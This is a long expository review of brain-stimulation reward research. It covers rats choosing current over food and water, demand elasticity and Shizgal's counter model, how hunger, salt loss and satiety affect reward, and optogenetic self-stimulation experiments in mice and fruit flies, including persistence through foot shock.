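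### Twenty days at the lever

In the tests where rats went hungry, they had an hour or less each day to eat. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, let one rat stimulate itself at any time for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 42,000 a day and 840,000 in all. Valenstein and Beer ended the session, and saw no sign in the daily records that the rat would have stopped on its own.

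Unlike the rat of the popular story, this rat must have left the lever to drink, because a rat cannot live for 20 days without water. It almost certainly left to eat as well, since a rat would be very unlikely to keep pressing for 20 days without food. It had time for both, because at the fast rates Olds recorded in the posterior hypothalamus, 42,000 presses would take less than eight and a half hours. The average doesn't show how this rat divided its day, how much it slept or whether it lost weight, and another rat might have behaved differently. Still, a rat can take a very large amount of stimulation and stay alive if it doesn't have to fit its meals and the stimulation into the same hour.

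### Raising the price

In Rossi and Stutz's experiment, one press bought a burst of current and one press bought a pellet. Experimenters can make a reward more expensive by requiring more presses for it, and then measure how much of it the animal still earns. Economists describe the result with elasticity, which compares the change in the amount bought with the change in price. For small changes, if *Q* is the amount earned and *P* is the price in presses, then

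*E* = (percentage change in *Q*) ÷ (percentage change in *P*).

Elasticity is usually negative, because animals take less of a reward when it requires more presses. The total number of presses is *P* × *Q*. If *E* is between 0 and −1, demand is inelastic, and the animal presses more in total as *P* rises. If *E* is below −1, demand is elastic, and the animal presses less in total as *P* rises.

Suppose, for example, that a rat earns 300 pellets a day when each takes one press, and still earns 290 when each takes two. Its presses for food rise from 300 to 580, so its demand for food is inelastic. Suppose it also earns 2,000 bursts of current at one press each, but only 800 at two. Its presses for current fall from 2,000 to 1,600, so its demand for current is elastic. At one press per reward, the rat presses far more for current than for food, yet it gives up a much smaller share of its food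 when the required presses double.

According to Shizgal, Hursh and Natelson found this pattern in 1981 in rats tested in a closed economy, where they had to earn all their food in the test chamber. As each reward required more work, the rats largely maintained the amount of food they earned but let the amount of brain stimulation fall sharply. Access to stimulation elsewhere can't explain the difference, because rats can't stimulate themselves in their home cages.

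Going without food creates a growing deficit in the body, and going without stimulation does not. Shizgal doubts that this is a sufficient explanation, because animals in a closed economy can keep working harder as food takes more work to earn, even while they maintain or gain weight. He thinks that an animal also learns what each reward is and where to find it. A rat can learn that food comes only from the test chamber and act accordingly. The electrode sends a strong signal of value without the sights, smells and tastes that would identify a natural reward. In Shizgal's view, the rat knows that the lever gives it something valuable but cannot tell what.

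An experiment by Green and Rachlin in 1991 fits this idea. They tested how readily rats replaced one reward with another when the relative number of lever presses required for each changed. Food and water were poor substitutes for each other, as one would expect, since dry food does not relieve thirst. Brain stimulation was a good substitute for both. Rats switched between stimulation and food or water about as readily as they switched between two levers that both delivered stimulation. Green and Rachlin suggested that stimulation acts as a general reward, which would help to explain why Rossi and Stutz's rats gave up both water and food for it.

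Olds's experiment with the electrified grid measured the strongest shock that rats would endure for a few rewards, whereas the elasticity studies measured how the total number of rewards they took changed as each one became harder to get. The rats' willingness to endure shock therefore need not contradict those studies, even if the current did not dull the pain. A rat might endure a strong shock for its first bursts of current and still take far fewer of the thousands that follow if each became harder to get.

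The rats that starved themselves were tested under conditions that favored the current, because each burst took little effort and arrived immediately. Studies that varied the number of presses required suggest that if each burst had taken 50 presses, the rats would have taken much less current and had more time to eat.

### When rats choose sugar

In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (McMurray, Conway and Roitman, 2017), hungry rats never preferred stimulation to sugar pellets. McMurray and colleagues kept five rats at about 90% of their normal weight and let them choose between the pellets and stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle in the lateral hypothalamus, the area where earlier experimenters had most often seen self-deprivation. Each rat's stimulation frequencies ranged from one that was barely rewarding to one that produced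 95% of its fastest pressing rate. The sugar option was either one pellet or two.

The rats chose one sugar pellet significantly more often than current at the lowest and middle frequencies, and two pellets significantly more often than current at the two lowest frequencies. They showed no clear preference in the other comparisons. Raising the frequency did not reliably reduce their preference for sugar, although they seemed to choose two pellets slightly less often at the higher frequencies.

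The five rats in the final experiment tended to prefer sugar more strongly as the session went on, which is surprising because one might expect them to turn to the current once they were full. In a separate experiment by McMurray and colleagues, 13 other rats slowed down during the session when choosing between different numbers of pellets, but kept going for the whole hour when choosing between different frequencies of current.

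The experiment's design probably made the rats more likely to choose sugar. To begin each trial, a rat had to poke its nose into the tray where the pellets arrived, and after each reward it had to wait five seconds for the next trial. The wait prevented the rapid pressing that Olds saw and gave the effect of each burst time to fade. Sugar is also more tempting than plain food, and the thirsty rats in the 1968 experiment had already switched from the current to sweetened water. Conover and Shizgal also found that rats chose sucrose over weak current but switched to the current when it was strong enough.

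The lack of a clear preference at the higher frequencies does not show that the rats valued sugar and current equally, because there were only five rats and a larger group might have shown a preference. McMurray and colleagues also fed the rats after each session, so choosing the current did not mean going without food. The experiment does show that hunger and an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle are not enough to make a rat neglect food.

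### When a rat deprives itself

Rats will give up their only daily chance to eat when they can get brief, intense bursts of current in the lateral hypothalamus without interruption. Shizgal cites Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment and Frank and Stutz's 1984 review of research on self-deprivation for this finding. The finding is solid, though the conditions are much narrower than the popular story suggests. Rossi and Stutz's eight rats had no other source of food or water, and they neglected both almost completely.

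The evidence is better for some conditions than for others. Mogenson varied the strength of the current within the same rats, and their choices changed with it, so strength clearly matters. Sweetening the water also changed what rats chose. The evidence that the electrode's position matters comes from comparisons between rats, in which position and strength of reward varied together. The evidence for the effect of limited time comes from comparisons between experiments that differed in many other ways, and the long-access evidence comes from a single rat.

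A direct test of the time limit would take rats that had deprived themselves of food in daily half-hour sessions and give them access to both the food and stimulation levers 24 hours a day. If the rats then ate enough to maintain their weight, the short sessions had been causing much of the harm. If they kept losing weight, the popular story that rats starve themselves for stimulation would be closer to the truth.

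Rossi and Stutz's rats also provide evidence on whether anchoring can rescue an animal that has begun to neglect food. A rat that eats almost nothing grows hungrier each day, so if reward depends on need, food should become more attractive until the rat prefers it to the current. None of the eight rats came to prefer food over the four days. Hunger may have made food more attractive, but not enough, or it may have made the current more attractive as well.

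## Experiments that change the animal's hunger, thirst or salt need

Hunger may have made the current more attractive to Rossi and Stutz's rats, which deprived themselves of food. If so, brain stimulation becomes more rewarding as bodily need grows, as expected of a reward tied to the body's needs. Experimenters have tested this by changing an animal's needs and measuring how hard it works for current. Long food shortages often make the current more rewarding. A salt shortage does not, and a stomach full of sugar makes the current only slightly less rewarding, if at all.

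### Hunger and the value of the current

In 1962 Margules and Olds studied electrode sites where current made rats eat. They reported in *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* that going without food often greatly increased the rate of self-stimulation at these sites. Hoebel and Teitelbaum reported in the same year that overfeeding slowed self-stimulation at such sites. At least at some sites, then, current is like food in that it is more rewarding to a hungry rat.

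The rate of pressing is a poor measure of reward because a hungry rat may simply be more active. Later experimenters therefore varied the number of pulses per second in each burst of current. A rat ignores bursts with too few pulses, then presses faster as the frequency rises, until it reaches its top speed. If hunger only made the rat more energetic, its top speed should rise, whereas if hunger made the current more rewarding, the rat should start working at lower frequencies, which would shift the curve of pressing rate against frequency to the left.

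In *Curve-shift analysis of self-stimulation in food-restricted rats* (1995), Abrahamsen, Berman and Carr found that long-term food restriction consistently lowered both the stimulation frequency at which rats began to press and the frequency at which they pressed at half their top speed. The rats' top speed stayed about the same, so the shift looks like a change in reward rather than in their ability to press.

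Fulton, Woodside and Shizgal (2000) looked for the signal through which a food shortage affects the reward system. They tested leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases. As *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* explains, animals with more fat release more leptin, so its level indicates how much energy the body has stored. If a hungry rat finds stimulation more rewarding because its leptin is low, putting leptin into its brain should reverse the effect.

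At five sites near the fornix, a bundle of fibres that passes through the hypothalamus, food restriction made the current more rewarding and leptin made it less rewarding. At some neighbouring sites, food restriction had no effect and leptin made the current more rewarding. A review of leptin as a treatment for anorexia, *Clinical Trials Required to Assess Potential Benefits and Side Effects of Treatment*, describes these opposite effects as not yet fully understood. Only some self-stimulation sites therefore respond to the body's energy reserves, so a small experiment could find a strong effect of hunger or none, depending on where the electrodes were.

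An electrode excites many kinds of neuron at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones hunger affects. In *Chronic food restriction enhances dopamine-mediated intracranial self-stimulation*, Gnazzo, Mourra and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem with optogenetic stimulation, which activates chosen neurons with light. They bred 13 mice with light-sensitive dopamine neurons and let them press a lever for half-second bursts of light in the ventral tegmental area. Some mice ate freely, and the researchers kept the others at 85% of their starting weight.

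After two weeks, the hungry mice were pressing about 1,950 times per hour-long session. The well-fed mice reached only about half that rate, even after more than three weeks. Gnazzo and colleagues then swapped the diets. The newly well-fed mice pressed about a third less than before, and the newly hungry mice pressed nearly twice as much. Because the light acted directly on the dopamine neurons, hunger must have changed those neurons or something their signals reach.

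It is less certain that the light became more rewarding, since the researchers measured only presses and hungry mice may have been more active. The mice also had a second lever that did nothing. The hungry group preferred the working lever by day 3 and the well-fed group by day 10, and greater activity alone would not produce that preference. But the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, as did the difference in pressing after the swap.

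### What a shifted curve can mean

Even a curve that moves to the left does not prove that the reward circuitry has become more sensitive. Breton, Mullett and colleagues (2013), in *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*, explain the problem with a model of how much time a rat spends working. The model depends on both the strength of the current and its price, which is how long the rat must hold down a lever to get it. In simplified form, the model is

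*U* = *F*ᵍ ÷ (*F*ᵍ + *H*ᵍ)

*T* = *U*ᵃ ÷ (*U*ᵃ + (*P* ÷ *K*)ᵃ).

Here *U* is the intensity of the reward, as a fraction of the maximum the current can produce. *F* is the pulse frequency, and *H* is the frequency that produces half the maximum intensity. *T* is the time the rat spends working, scaled from 0 at its minimum to 1 at its maximum. *P* is the price, and *K* is the price at which the rat works half the time for the most intense reward. The exponents *g* and *a* determine how steeply the curves rise.

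The rat works half the time when *U* equals *P* ÷ *K*. If *g* is 2, *H* is 60 pulses a second, and *P* is a fifth of *K*, this happens at 30 pulses a second. Hunger could lower that to 20 by making the reward circuitry more sensitive, so that *H* falls from 60 to 40. It could also do so by doubling *K* while *H* stayed at 60. *K* rises if effort bothers the rat less, or if resting and grooming become less attractive. Either change would produce the same shift and, if *P* was low to begin with, would hardly affect the rat's top rate.

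An experimenter can separate the two by varying the work required for each reward as well as the frequency. A change in *H* alters the frequency the rat needs, whereas a change in *K* alters how much work it will do. Breton and colleagues tested the method in six rats by changing the length of each burst of current. The model predicted that this would change the frequency the rats needed but not how much work they would do. The first prediction held in all six rats, the second in only three. Breton and colleagues suggest that at some sites the current activates two reward circuits in parallel. If they are right, hunger could affect one of these circuits and not the other.

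### Sugar against current

The evidence that need does not affect the reward from current comes mainly from experiments that Conover and Shizgal published in 1994, one of them with Woodside. Current is hard to compare with food because a rat has to pick up and chew food, and then it fills up. To remove both differences, Conover and Shizgal put one tube into the rat's mouth and another into its stomach. When the rat touched an empty drinking spout, a pump squirted a little sugar solution into its mouth, and the solution drained out of its stomach. When the rat touched a second spout, it received a burst of current in the lateral hypothalamus.

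The sugar stayed the same, while the number of pulses in each burst changed between two-minute trials. Shizgal and Conover illustrate the results with a rat that had gone 17 hours without food. It almost always chose the sugar when the burst was weak and the current when the burst was strong, and it had no preference when the burst had about 43 pulses.

The rat seems to have compared the current with the sugar and chosen the larger reward. The best evidence comes from its choices at 34 and 38 pulses. It worked for these bursts when there was no sugar, but gave them up when sugar was available. If it had taken any current strong enough to be worth having, it would have kept working for them.

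Conover and Shizgal then tested whether the rats could add the rewards together. They combined the sugar with a 43-pulse burst of current and offered current alone as the alternative. One rat had switched from sugar to current alone when the current reached 48 pulses. When the sugar came with the burst, the rat did not switch until 68 pulses, so the burst had made that option more valuable. Five of the six rats preferred sugar and current together to the same current alone. Shizgal and Conover compare this to weighing two objects together on a balance, which is possible only because both have weight.

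### Salt loss and a full stomach

In the next experiment, the researchers gave rats a diuretic drug, which made them lose sodium, and replaced the sugar with mildly salty water. The rats chose the salty water over current they would otherwise have worked for, but only when they were short of sodium. When current was the only reward available, the lack of sodium made almost no difference to how they worked for it. Their need for salt had made the salty water more rewarding without changing the value of the current.

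Another experiment tested the effect of a full stomach. The rats chose between current alone and the same current with sugar, and neither option changed during the 30-minute session. The rat in the published example kept preferring the combination when its stomach tube was open, but when the tube was closed and the sugar collected in its gut, that preference had disappeared by the end of the session. Two other rats came to prefer the current alone, which means the sugar was now making the combination worse.

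With the tube closed, the rats took in an average of about 30 millilitres in half an hour. At the concentration Conover and Shizgal used, that is roughly ten grams of sugar, about two-thirds of the weight of dry food a rat eats in a day. After this meal, rats still worked for current at nearly the same strengths as before. In *Neural basis of utility estimation* (Shizgal, 1997), one rat needed no more current than before, and others needed modestly more.

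Shizgal describes a similar result with ovarian hormones, which changed rats' weight and preference for sugar but not the amount of current the rats needed in the lateral hypothalamus. Another group did find that ovarian hormones had a statistically significant effect on how rewarding the current was. Shizgal considers this effect very small because it was within the variation that the group accepted as normal in a single session.

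### How need enters the calculation

The 1994 results suggest where in the brain need affects reward. The rats could compare sugar with current and add the two together, so the brain must at some stage put both on a single scale. If need acted after that stage, it would also change the value of the current, because the two rewards would already be combined into a total that didn't distinguish taste from current. But need changed the value of salty water and sugar while hardly changing the value of the current. Need must therefore act before the signals from taste and current are combined, and the electrode must add its signal after the point where need acts.

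This order also makes sense for an animal that has to correct particular deficits. A rat short of salt should want salt more without also wanting sugar more. If the brain converted salt and sugar to a common scale of value before adjusting for need, a lack of salt would raise the value of both. The brain therefore has to make the adjustment while it can still tell salty from sweet. Shizgal and Conover acknowledged that they had not yet tested whether salt loss affects only the value of salt and energy loss affects only the value of sugar.

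Hunger and thirst have separate effects on the behaviour that brain stimulation triggers. Devor, Wise and colleagues (1970), in *Physiological control of hypothalamically elicited feeding and drinking*, studied 17 rats that both ate and drank during electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus. Food intake reduced the eating that stimulation caused but not the drinking, and water intake reduced the drinking but not the eating. Going without food or water had the opposite effects.

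In these rats, the current must have acted before the brain had taken hunger and thirst into account. But Devor and colleagues measured eating and drinking, not how hard the rats would work for current, so their results don't show that thirst makes the current more rewarding. Since current at feeding sites is also rewarding, the same electrode might make a rat eat by acting before the brain accounts for need and reward it by acting afterward.

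The signals from taste and current could combine in two ways. The neurons that the electrode excites might normally carry the value of food, already adjusted for need, to the part of the brain that makes the choice, so the current would add impulses to a pathway that food also uses. Alternatively, these neurons might carry no information about taste, and their signal might combine with the value of food at a later stage. Conover and Shizgal's results fit both possibilities. In monkeys, Rolls and colleagues recorded food-responsive neurons of the kind that the first possibility requires, but this does not establish which possibility is correct.

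Under either arrangement, the needs of an animal with an electrode still change how rewarding it finds food and drink. A salt-deprived rat still finds salty water more rewarding, and a full rat still loses interest in sugar. But these needs don't change how rewarding the current is.

### Why the brain accepts such a crude signal

It is surprising that the current rewards a rat at all, because the electrode makes many neighbouring neurons fire in step, which food would almost certainly never do. When a similar current excites the auditory nerve, a person hears noise, not speech. Shizgal's explanation depends on the counter model, which Gallistel and others developed to predict how rewarding a burst of current will be.

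In the counter model, the strength of the reward from a burst of a given length depends only on the total number of times the relevant neurons fire, not on which of them fire or in what order. In Shizgal's example, 100 neurons that fire 10 times each produce the same reward as 20 neurons that fire 50 times each, because both total 1,000 firings.

Experimenters can test this because a stronger current reaches more neurons and a higher pulse frequency makes each neuron fire more often. Above about 340 pulses a second, according to Breton and colleagues, the neurons can't keep up. Below that limit, raising the frequency should make up for a weaker current. Rats do treat a strong, low-frequency burst and a weaker, high-frequency burst as equally good when the experimenter balances the two, a result Shizgal describes as very robust.

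Once the total rate of firing is high enough, raising it further adds little to the reward. Lengthening a burst also stops increasing the reward after a second or two, so rats show little preference between a burst of a few seconds and a much longer one at the same strength.

If the brain represents value by a total number of firings, a crude current can produce the same total as a good meal. But to represent a taste as salty and not sweet, the brain needs certain neurons to fire, or a certain pattern of firing, and an electrode would disrupt both. Shizgal compares a signal that carries only a total with vision in dim light, when only one class of light receptor is active. A person can then judge brightness, which is more like value, but not colour, because one number cannot represent both.

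Experiments on vision give some support to this idea. In one part of a monkey's visual cortex, neighbouring neurons respond to the same direction of movement. Newsome and his colleagues stimulated a small group of these neurons while the monkey judged which way a pattern of dots was moving. The current shifted the monkey's judgement towards the direction those neurons respond to, much as if more dots had moved that way. There too, the current could stand in for a natural signal because the neurons it reached all responded to the same direction.

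The evidence for the counter model comes from bursts of current. Shizgal infers, but has not shown, that the brain also counts the impulses that food produces. To confirm this, researchers would have to identify the neurons that make the current rewarding and record from them while an animal eats. If he is right, the current's power comes from the common scale that the rat needs for ordinary choices, because a value on that scale does not indicate its source.

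### What, when and how much

In Shizgal's view, the brain processes information about a reward in three channels at once. The perceptual channel registers what the reward is, where it is and how much there is. The timing channel tracks how often the reward comes and how long it takes to arrive. The evaluative channel estimates what the reward is worth to the animal at that moment.

Only the evaluative channel should depend on need. A hungry animal should want a fruit more, but it would gain nothing from seeing the fruit as larger than it is. The evaluative channel can even change whether a sensation is pleasant. Something cool on the skin is refreshing to an overheated animal but unpleasant to a cold one.

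The current appears to produce a strong signal in the evaluative channel and a usable one in the timing channel. Rats will accept weaker bursts instead of stronger ones if the weaker ones come often enough. They also value a burst less the longer they wait for it, and its value falls along the same kind of curve as the value of food. But the current produces no interpretable signal in the perceptual channel, which would explain why rats treat it as a substitute for both food and water.

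### Reconciling the results

Shizgal wrote in 1997 that his account was "not easily reconciled" with the evidence that severe food restriction makes current more rewarding. If need acts before the electrode's signal arrives, hunger should not affect that signal. He suggested that the effect of food restriction might depend on where the electrode is, or that hunger might strengthen the pursuit of rewards in general.

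Three years later, Fulton, Woodside and Shizgal's results supported the first suggestion. Food restriction made current more rewarding near the fornix but not at some nearby sites. If most of the electrodes in the 1994 experiments were at sites where food restriction has no such effect, both sets of results could be correct. Differences in electrode position might also explain why a stomach full of sugar left the value of current unchanged in one rat and lowered it a little in others.

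The experiments also differed in which need they changed and for how long. The sugar collected in the gut within half an hour, whereas rats on restricted food were short of energy for days or weeks and lost weight. Signals from the gut might adjust the value of particular tastes during a meal, while a long shortage of energy makes the whole reward system respond more strongly. Low leptin could be one sign of this shortage. A lack of salt would not call for the same general response, because only salt can correct it.

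Gnazzo and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since hunger made the animals pursue direct stimulation of their dopamine neurons more strongly, with no food involved. If hunger increases the value of every reward by the same proportion, it makes a rat work harder for current without changing which reward it prefers. That could help to explain why Rossi and Stutz's rats still chose current after four days with almost no food. Hunger should also have given food an extra advantage by making it taste better, but strong current in the medial forebrain bundle may have been so much more rewarding than food that the rats still preferred it.

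The explanation does not easily account for the sites that food restriction did not affect. A general increase should make current more rewarding at every site, so hunger must act on only some of the reward pathways. Breton and colleagues' evidence for two parallel circuits makes this plausible, but they did not test hunger. The explanation also does not account for why leptin made current more rewarding at some of these sites. They might belong to pathways for activities that compete with feeding, such as mating, which a well-fed animal is freer to pursue. This is a guess that needs support from experiments connecting those sites with particular activities.

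Testing all of these needs in the same rats, with electrodes at both kinds of site, would help separate the effects of electrode position and need. Each rat would work for current after weeks of restricted food, after losing salt, and after a large sugar meal. The researchers would vary both the frequency of the current and the work required to earn it. If position explains the conflict, a rat with an electrode near the fornix should respond to the sugar meal as well as to the long food shortage. If the length of the shortage matters more, the same rat should respond to weeks of hunger but hardly at all to one meal.

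## Stimulating identified neurons in mice and flies

Differences between electrode sites are hard to interpret because an electrode excites whatever kinds of neuron lie near its tip. *Recombinase-Driver Rat Lines* (Witten, Steinberg and colleagues, 2011) reports, for example, that fewer than 60% of the neurons in the rat ventral tegmental area release dopamine. Most of the others release GABA, which inhibits neurons, and some release glutamate, which excites them. Electrical stimulation of this area can therefore reward a rat without dopamine being responsible.

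By 2011 there were reasons to doubt that dopamine was responsible for self-stimulation. Rats still stimulated themselves, though less, after researchers had destroyed nearly all of their dopamine system. The fibres that seemed to carry the reward conducted impulses at a different speed from dopamine fibres. And in well-trained rats, self-stimulation seldom released measurable dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region where many dopamine fibres end.

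### Light in place of current

Witten and colleagues used optogenetic stimulation to test dopamine neurons on their own. They bred rats that produce the enzyme Cre only in cells that make dopamine or related chemicals. They injected the ventral tegmental area with a virus carrying the gene for channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that makes a neuron fire when blue light strikes it. A cell needs Cre to use this gene, so although the virus could enter any neuron nearby, only the dopamine neurons became sensitive to light. In one line of these rats, 99% of the light-sensitive cells in the area had the chemical marker of dopamine neurons, so the method rarely affected the wrong kind of cell. It did miss many dopamine neurons, because only 61% of the cells with the marker became light-sensitive.

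Each rat had an optical fibre above the area and could poke its nose into either of two holes. A poke in one hole triggered a second of light, in 20 short pulses, and a poke in the other did nothing. By the third and fourth days, the rats averaged more than 4,000 pokes at the working hole and fewer than 100 at the other. Littermates without Cre, which had the same virus and fibre, showed no preference between the holes, so the sight or warmth of the light does not explain the poking.

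Olds's critics had suggested that current merely excited his rats, and Witten and colleagues ran two tests of that idea. When they switched off the light, the rats' rate of poking fell below 10% of its earlier level within five minutes. In the other test, they gave noncontingent stimulation: the light came as often as each rat had earned it before, but at unpredictable moments that didn't depend on poking. The rats poked much less, though they should have kept poking if the light had only excited them.

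Activating dopamine neurons is therefore enough to produce self-stimulation, but it isn't the only way. *Optical Intracranial Self-Stimulation (oICSS)*, a 2024 review by Song, Soler-Cedeño and Xi, lists experiments in which rodents worked to activate neurons that release glutamate or serotonin, or to silence certain neurons that release GABA. Song and colleagues also report that dopamine neurons projecting mainly to the core of the nucleus accumbens support self-stimulation, while some of those projecting to its outer shell do not. An electrode in the same region could reward a rat through any of several kinds of cell.

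Animals also work for stimulation further along the dopamine pathway. In *Positive Reinforcement Mediated by Midbrain Dopamine Neurons*, rats worked for light on the ends of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. In *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens*, Cole, Robinson and Berridge (2018) bypassed the dopamine neurons and activated cells that normally respond to dopamine. Mice worked intensely to activate cells with the D1 type of dopamine receptor, but the results for cells with the D2 type were mixed.

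Mice also seem not to become sated by this stimulation. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) trained mice to press a lever to activate dopamine neurons in a part of the midbrain next to the ventral tegmental area. The pressing did not decline as it does when an animal fills up on food. When the number of presses required for each burst of light changed, the mice adjusted their rate of pressing, as if to keep the light coming at a certain rate. Hursh and Natelson's rats had instead taken less current as it became harder to earn. But those rats also had to earn their food, whereas the mice had no natural reward to work for.

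### Working through foot shock

In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) tested whether mice would accept electric shocks to get this stimulation. They first trained mice for 12 days to press a lever for light that activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. Each reward was a 15-second series of light bursts that began five seconds after the last press needed to earn it. The mice could earn up to 80 rewards in two hours, and they soon earned all 80 within the first hour.

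The mice then had three more ordinary sessions, now limited to 40 rewards each, followed by four sessions in which every third reward came with a half-second shock to the feet. A new signal warned them of each shock. A mouse that took all 40 rewards in a session received 13 shocks.

By the last session, nearly all the mice had either kept going or almost stopped. Pascoli and colleagues classed a mouse as resistant if it gave up less than 20% of its earlier rewards, and as sensitive if it gave up more than 80%. They ran the same test on other mice that worked for cocaine or for a sugar solution:

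| Reward | Mice | Resistant | Sensitive | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on dopamine neurons | 34 | 23 | 10 | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 | 16 | 1 |
| Sugar solution | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

Pascoli and colleagues suggest that directly stimulating dopamine neurons may be much more addictive than any drug. Their mice could eat freely outside the test, and the researchers had chosen a shock strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar. The comparison with sugar therefore shows only that many mice will accept more pain for the light than for a treat they don't need. A starving mouse might well press through the same shocks for food, and it would be right to do so. The mice that worked for light gave up no meals for it, so they weren't depriving themselves of food.

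The light might also have dulled the pain, as brain stimulation may have done when Olds's rats crossed an electrified grid. Pascoli and colleagues found no difference in how quickly resistant and sensitive mice pulled their tails out of hot water, so the resistant mice were not generally less sensitive to pain. But if the light briefly dulled pain in all the mice, comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

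Other experiments have produced the same split. In 2018 the same Geneva laboratory repeated the test with 109 mice, and about 60% persisted. NCCR Synapsy, a Swiss research centre for mental illness, gives the same figure. In 2026, *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* reported three sessions with shocks of the same strength and duration as in 2015. It sorted the mice with a statistical clustering method instead of fixed cut-offs and again found one group that persisted and another that quickly cut back.

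### What sets the resistant mice apart

Before the shocks began, the resistant mice in the 2015 experiment did not seem to want the light more than the others did. They pressed about as often, earned their rewards about as quickly, and gave up at about the same point in a test that kept raising the number of presses required for each reward.

The two groups differed in one way during training. Mice often pressed again in the five seconds between earning a reward and receiving it, although these presses gained them nothing. Both groups did this about equally often at first, but by the last four training sessions the resistant mice did it more. Pascoli and colleagues interpret these presses as a sign of impulsiveness that develops with experience. The 2026 study found broader differences during training, in the number of pokes and the amount of light the mice obtained, so it is unclear how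 early signs of a mouse's later persistence can appear.

After the last shock session, the researchers looked for differences in the brain by examining 15 regions for a protein that recently active neurons make. To separate the effects of shock from those of persistence, they gave other mice as many shocks as the resistant or sensitive mice had received. In one part of the frontal cortex, activity was high both in the resistant mice and in the mice given the same number of shocks, so the shocks could explain it. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps an animal weigh its options, only the resistant mice had raised activity. Their neurons there also fired more readily when injected with current.

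To test whether this activity causes persistence, Pascoli and colleagues altered orbitofrontal neurons in 16 other mice so that a drug would quieten them. With the drug, five of the 16 resisted punishment. After six days without shocks, the researchers repeated the test without the drug, and 14 resisted. The drug always came first, so some mice may have persisted in the second test because they were used to the shocks. But a much higher proportion of mice, 23 of 34, had resisted in their first test without the drug, so quietening these neurons probably did reduce persistence.

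In 2018 the Geneva group traced the effect to the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, a region that helps turn decisions into actions. These connections were stronger in the mice that persisted. Strengthening them in mice that had given up made those mice start pressing despite the shocks, and weakening them in persistent mice had the opposite effect. The stronger connections are therefore a cause of persistence.

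Human addiction may work differently. In these experiments, persistence goes with stronger influence from the cortex. In *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, Lüscher, who led the Geneva experiments, contrasts this with evidence from people and animals that addiction involves habit and a loss of control by the prefrontal cortex. The review suggests that part of the disagreement may come from confusing seeking a drug with taking it.

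### Why mice with the same access differ

It is still unclear why the connections become stronger in some mice than in others. The mice in the 2018 experiment were genetically identical, according to Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018), so inherited differences can't explain the split. The share of cells that the virus had reached doesn't seem to explain it either, since it was almost unrelated to persistence among 71 of the Geneva mice, with a correlation of 0.075. In Witten's rats, by contrast, differences in the amount of light-sensitive protein below the fibre accounted for about half of the variation in how often the rats poked.

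The split was also largely stable over time. The Geneva group tested 26 mice in three rounds over two months, and the correlation between persistence in the first and last rounds was 0.88. Something lasting must have differed between the mice by the end of the first round. One of the researchers' hypotheses, according to Medical Xpress, is that experiences earlier in life had changed how the mice's genes were working.

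Small differences between mice might also have grown during the test. A mouse that happened to keep pressing after the first few shocks would get more stimulation, and more practice at pressing through shocks, than one that happened to stop. This could turn nearly identical mice into two distinct groups. To test this, researchers would need to measure the connections in the same mice before training, after training and after the first shocks. If the connections already differed before the first shock, the shocks could not have created that difference. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022) later studied cocaine in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* because it was still unclear when the connections changed.

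The cause matters for the evolutionary argument because natural selection can act only on inherited differences. If experience or chance determines which mice persist, selection cannot favour resistance. Wild mice are genetically diverse, however, and some may inherit more resistance than others, which an experiment on genetically identical mice could not detect.

### Fruit flies that ignore shock and sugar

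Fruit flies also have dopamine neurons that respond to rewards. Many belong to a cluster called PAM, which sends fibres to the mushroom body, the fly brain's centre for learning and memory (*Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons*). In *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences*, Jovanoski, Duquenoy and colleagues (2023) taught flies to associate an odour with light that activated these neurons, then measured what the flies would put up with to reach the odour. The flies had no lever, so this was not self-stimulation.

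The researchers starved the flies for about a day, then exposed them to one odour for two minutes without any reward. They next exposed them to a second odour for two minutes while red light activated a group of neurons that included about 130 in the PAM cluster. Immediately afterwards, about 100 flies at a time chose between the two arms of a maze, each with one of the odours. The researchers scored the choice as

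*PI* = (*R* − *N*) ÷ (*R* + *N*),

where *R* is the number of flies in the arm with the rewarded odour and *N* is the number in the other arm. A score of 1 means that every fly chose the rewarded odour, and 0 means an even split.

In the punishment test, the arm with the rewarded odour also delivered a 90-volt shock for 1.5 seconds out of every five, a standard way to teach flies to avoid an odour. Flies trained with sugar avoided this arm more as the test went on. Flies trained with light split about evenly between the arms, whether the test lasted 15, 30 or 60 seconds.

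Although the flies' choices were evenly split, the flies did not fall into two lasting types, resistant and sensitive, like the mice. Jovanoski and colleagues separated the flies by their first choice and tested them again 30 seconds later. About half of each group chose the shocked arm, so a fly's first choice was little help in predicting its second. The odour's attraction and the shock seem to have roughly balanced each other in most of the flies.

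In another test, hungry flies chose between an arm lined with sugar and an arm with plain paper and the rewarded odour. Untrained flies preferred the sugar, and flies trained with sugar split evenly. Flies trained with light strongly preferred the odour to the sugar.

Jovanoski and colleagues traced the effect to the dopamine neurons that supply two compartments of the mushroom body, β′2 and γ4. Activating both sets together produced the same disregard for shock and sugar, but activating smaller subsets did not. Different neurons in these sets normally respond to different rewards, such as sugar and water, so the researchers propose that the light resembles many rewards arriving at once. Green and Rachlin similarly thought that electrical current acts as a general reward in rats.

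### Attraction, dulled pain and false satiety

The flies endured the shock only partly because the odour attracted them. After researchers activated the neurons for two minutes without any odour, the flies were worse at avoiding shock. This effect was still present after ten minutes but gone after an hour, and sugar did not produce it. The punishment test came straight after training, so some of the flies' apparent determination was probably a weaker reaction to shock. This makes it more important to test whether stimulation also dulls pain in mice during the shock sessions.

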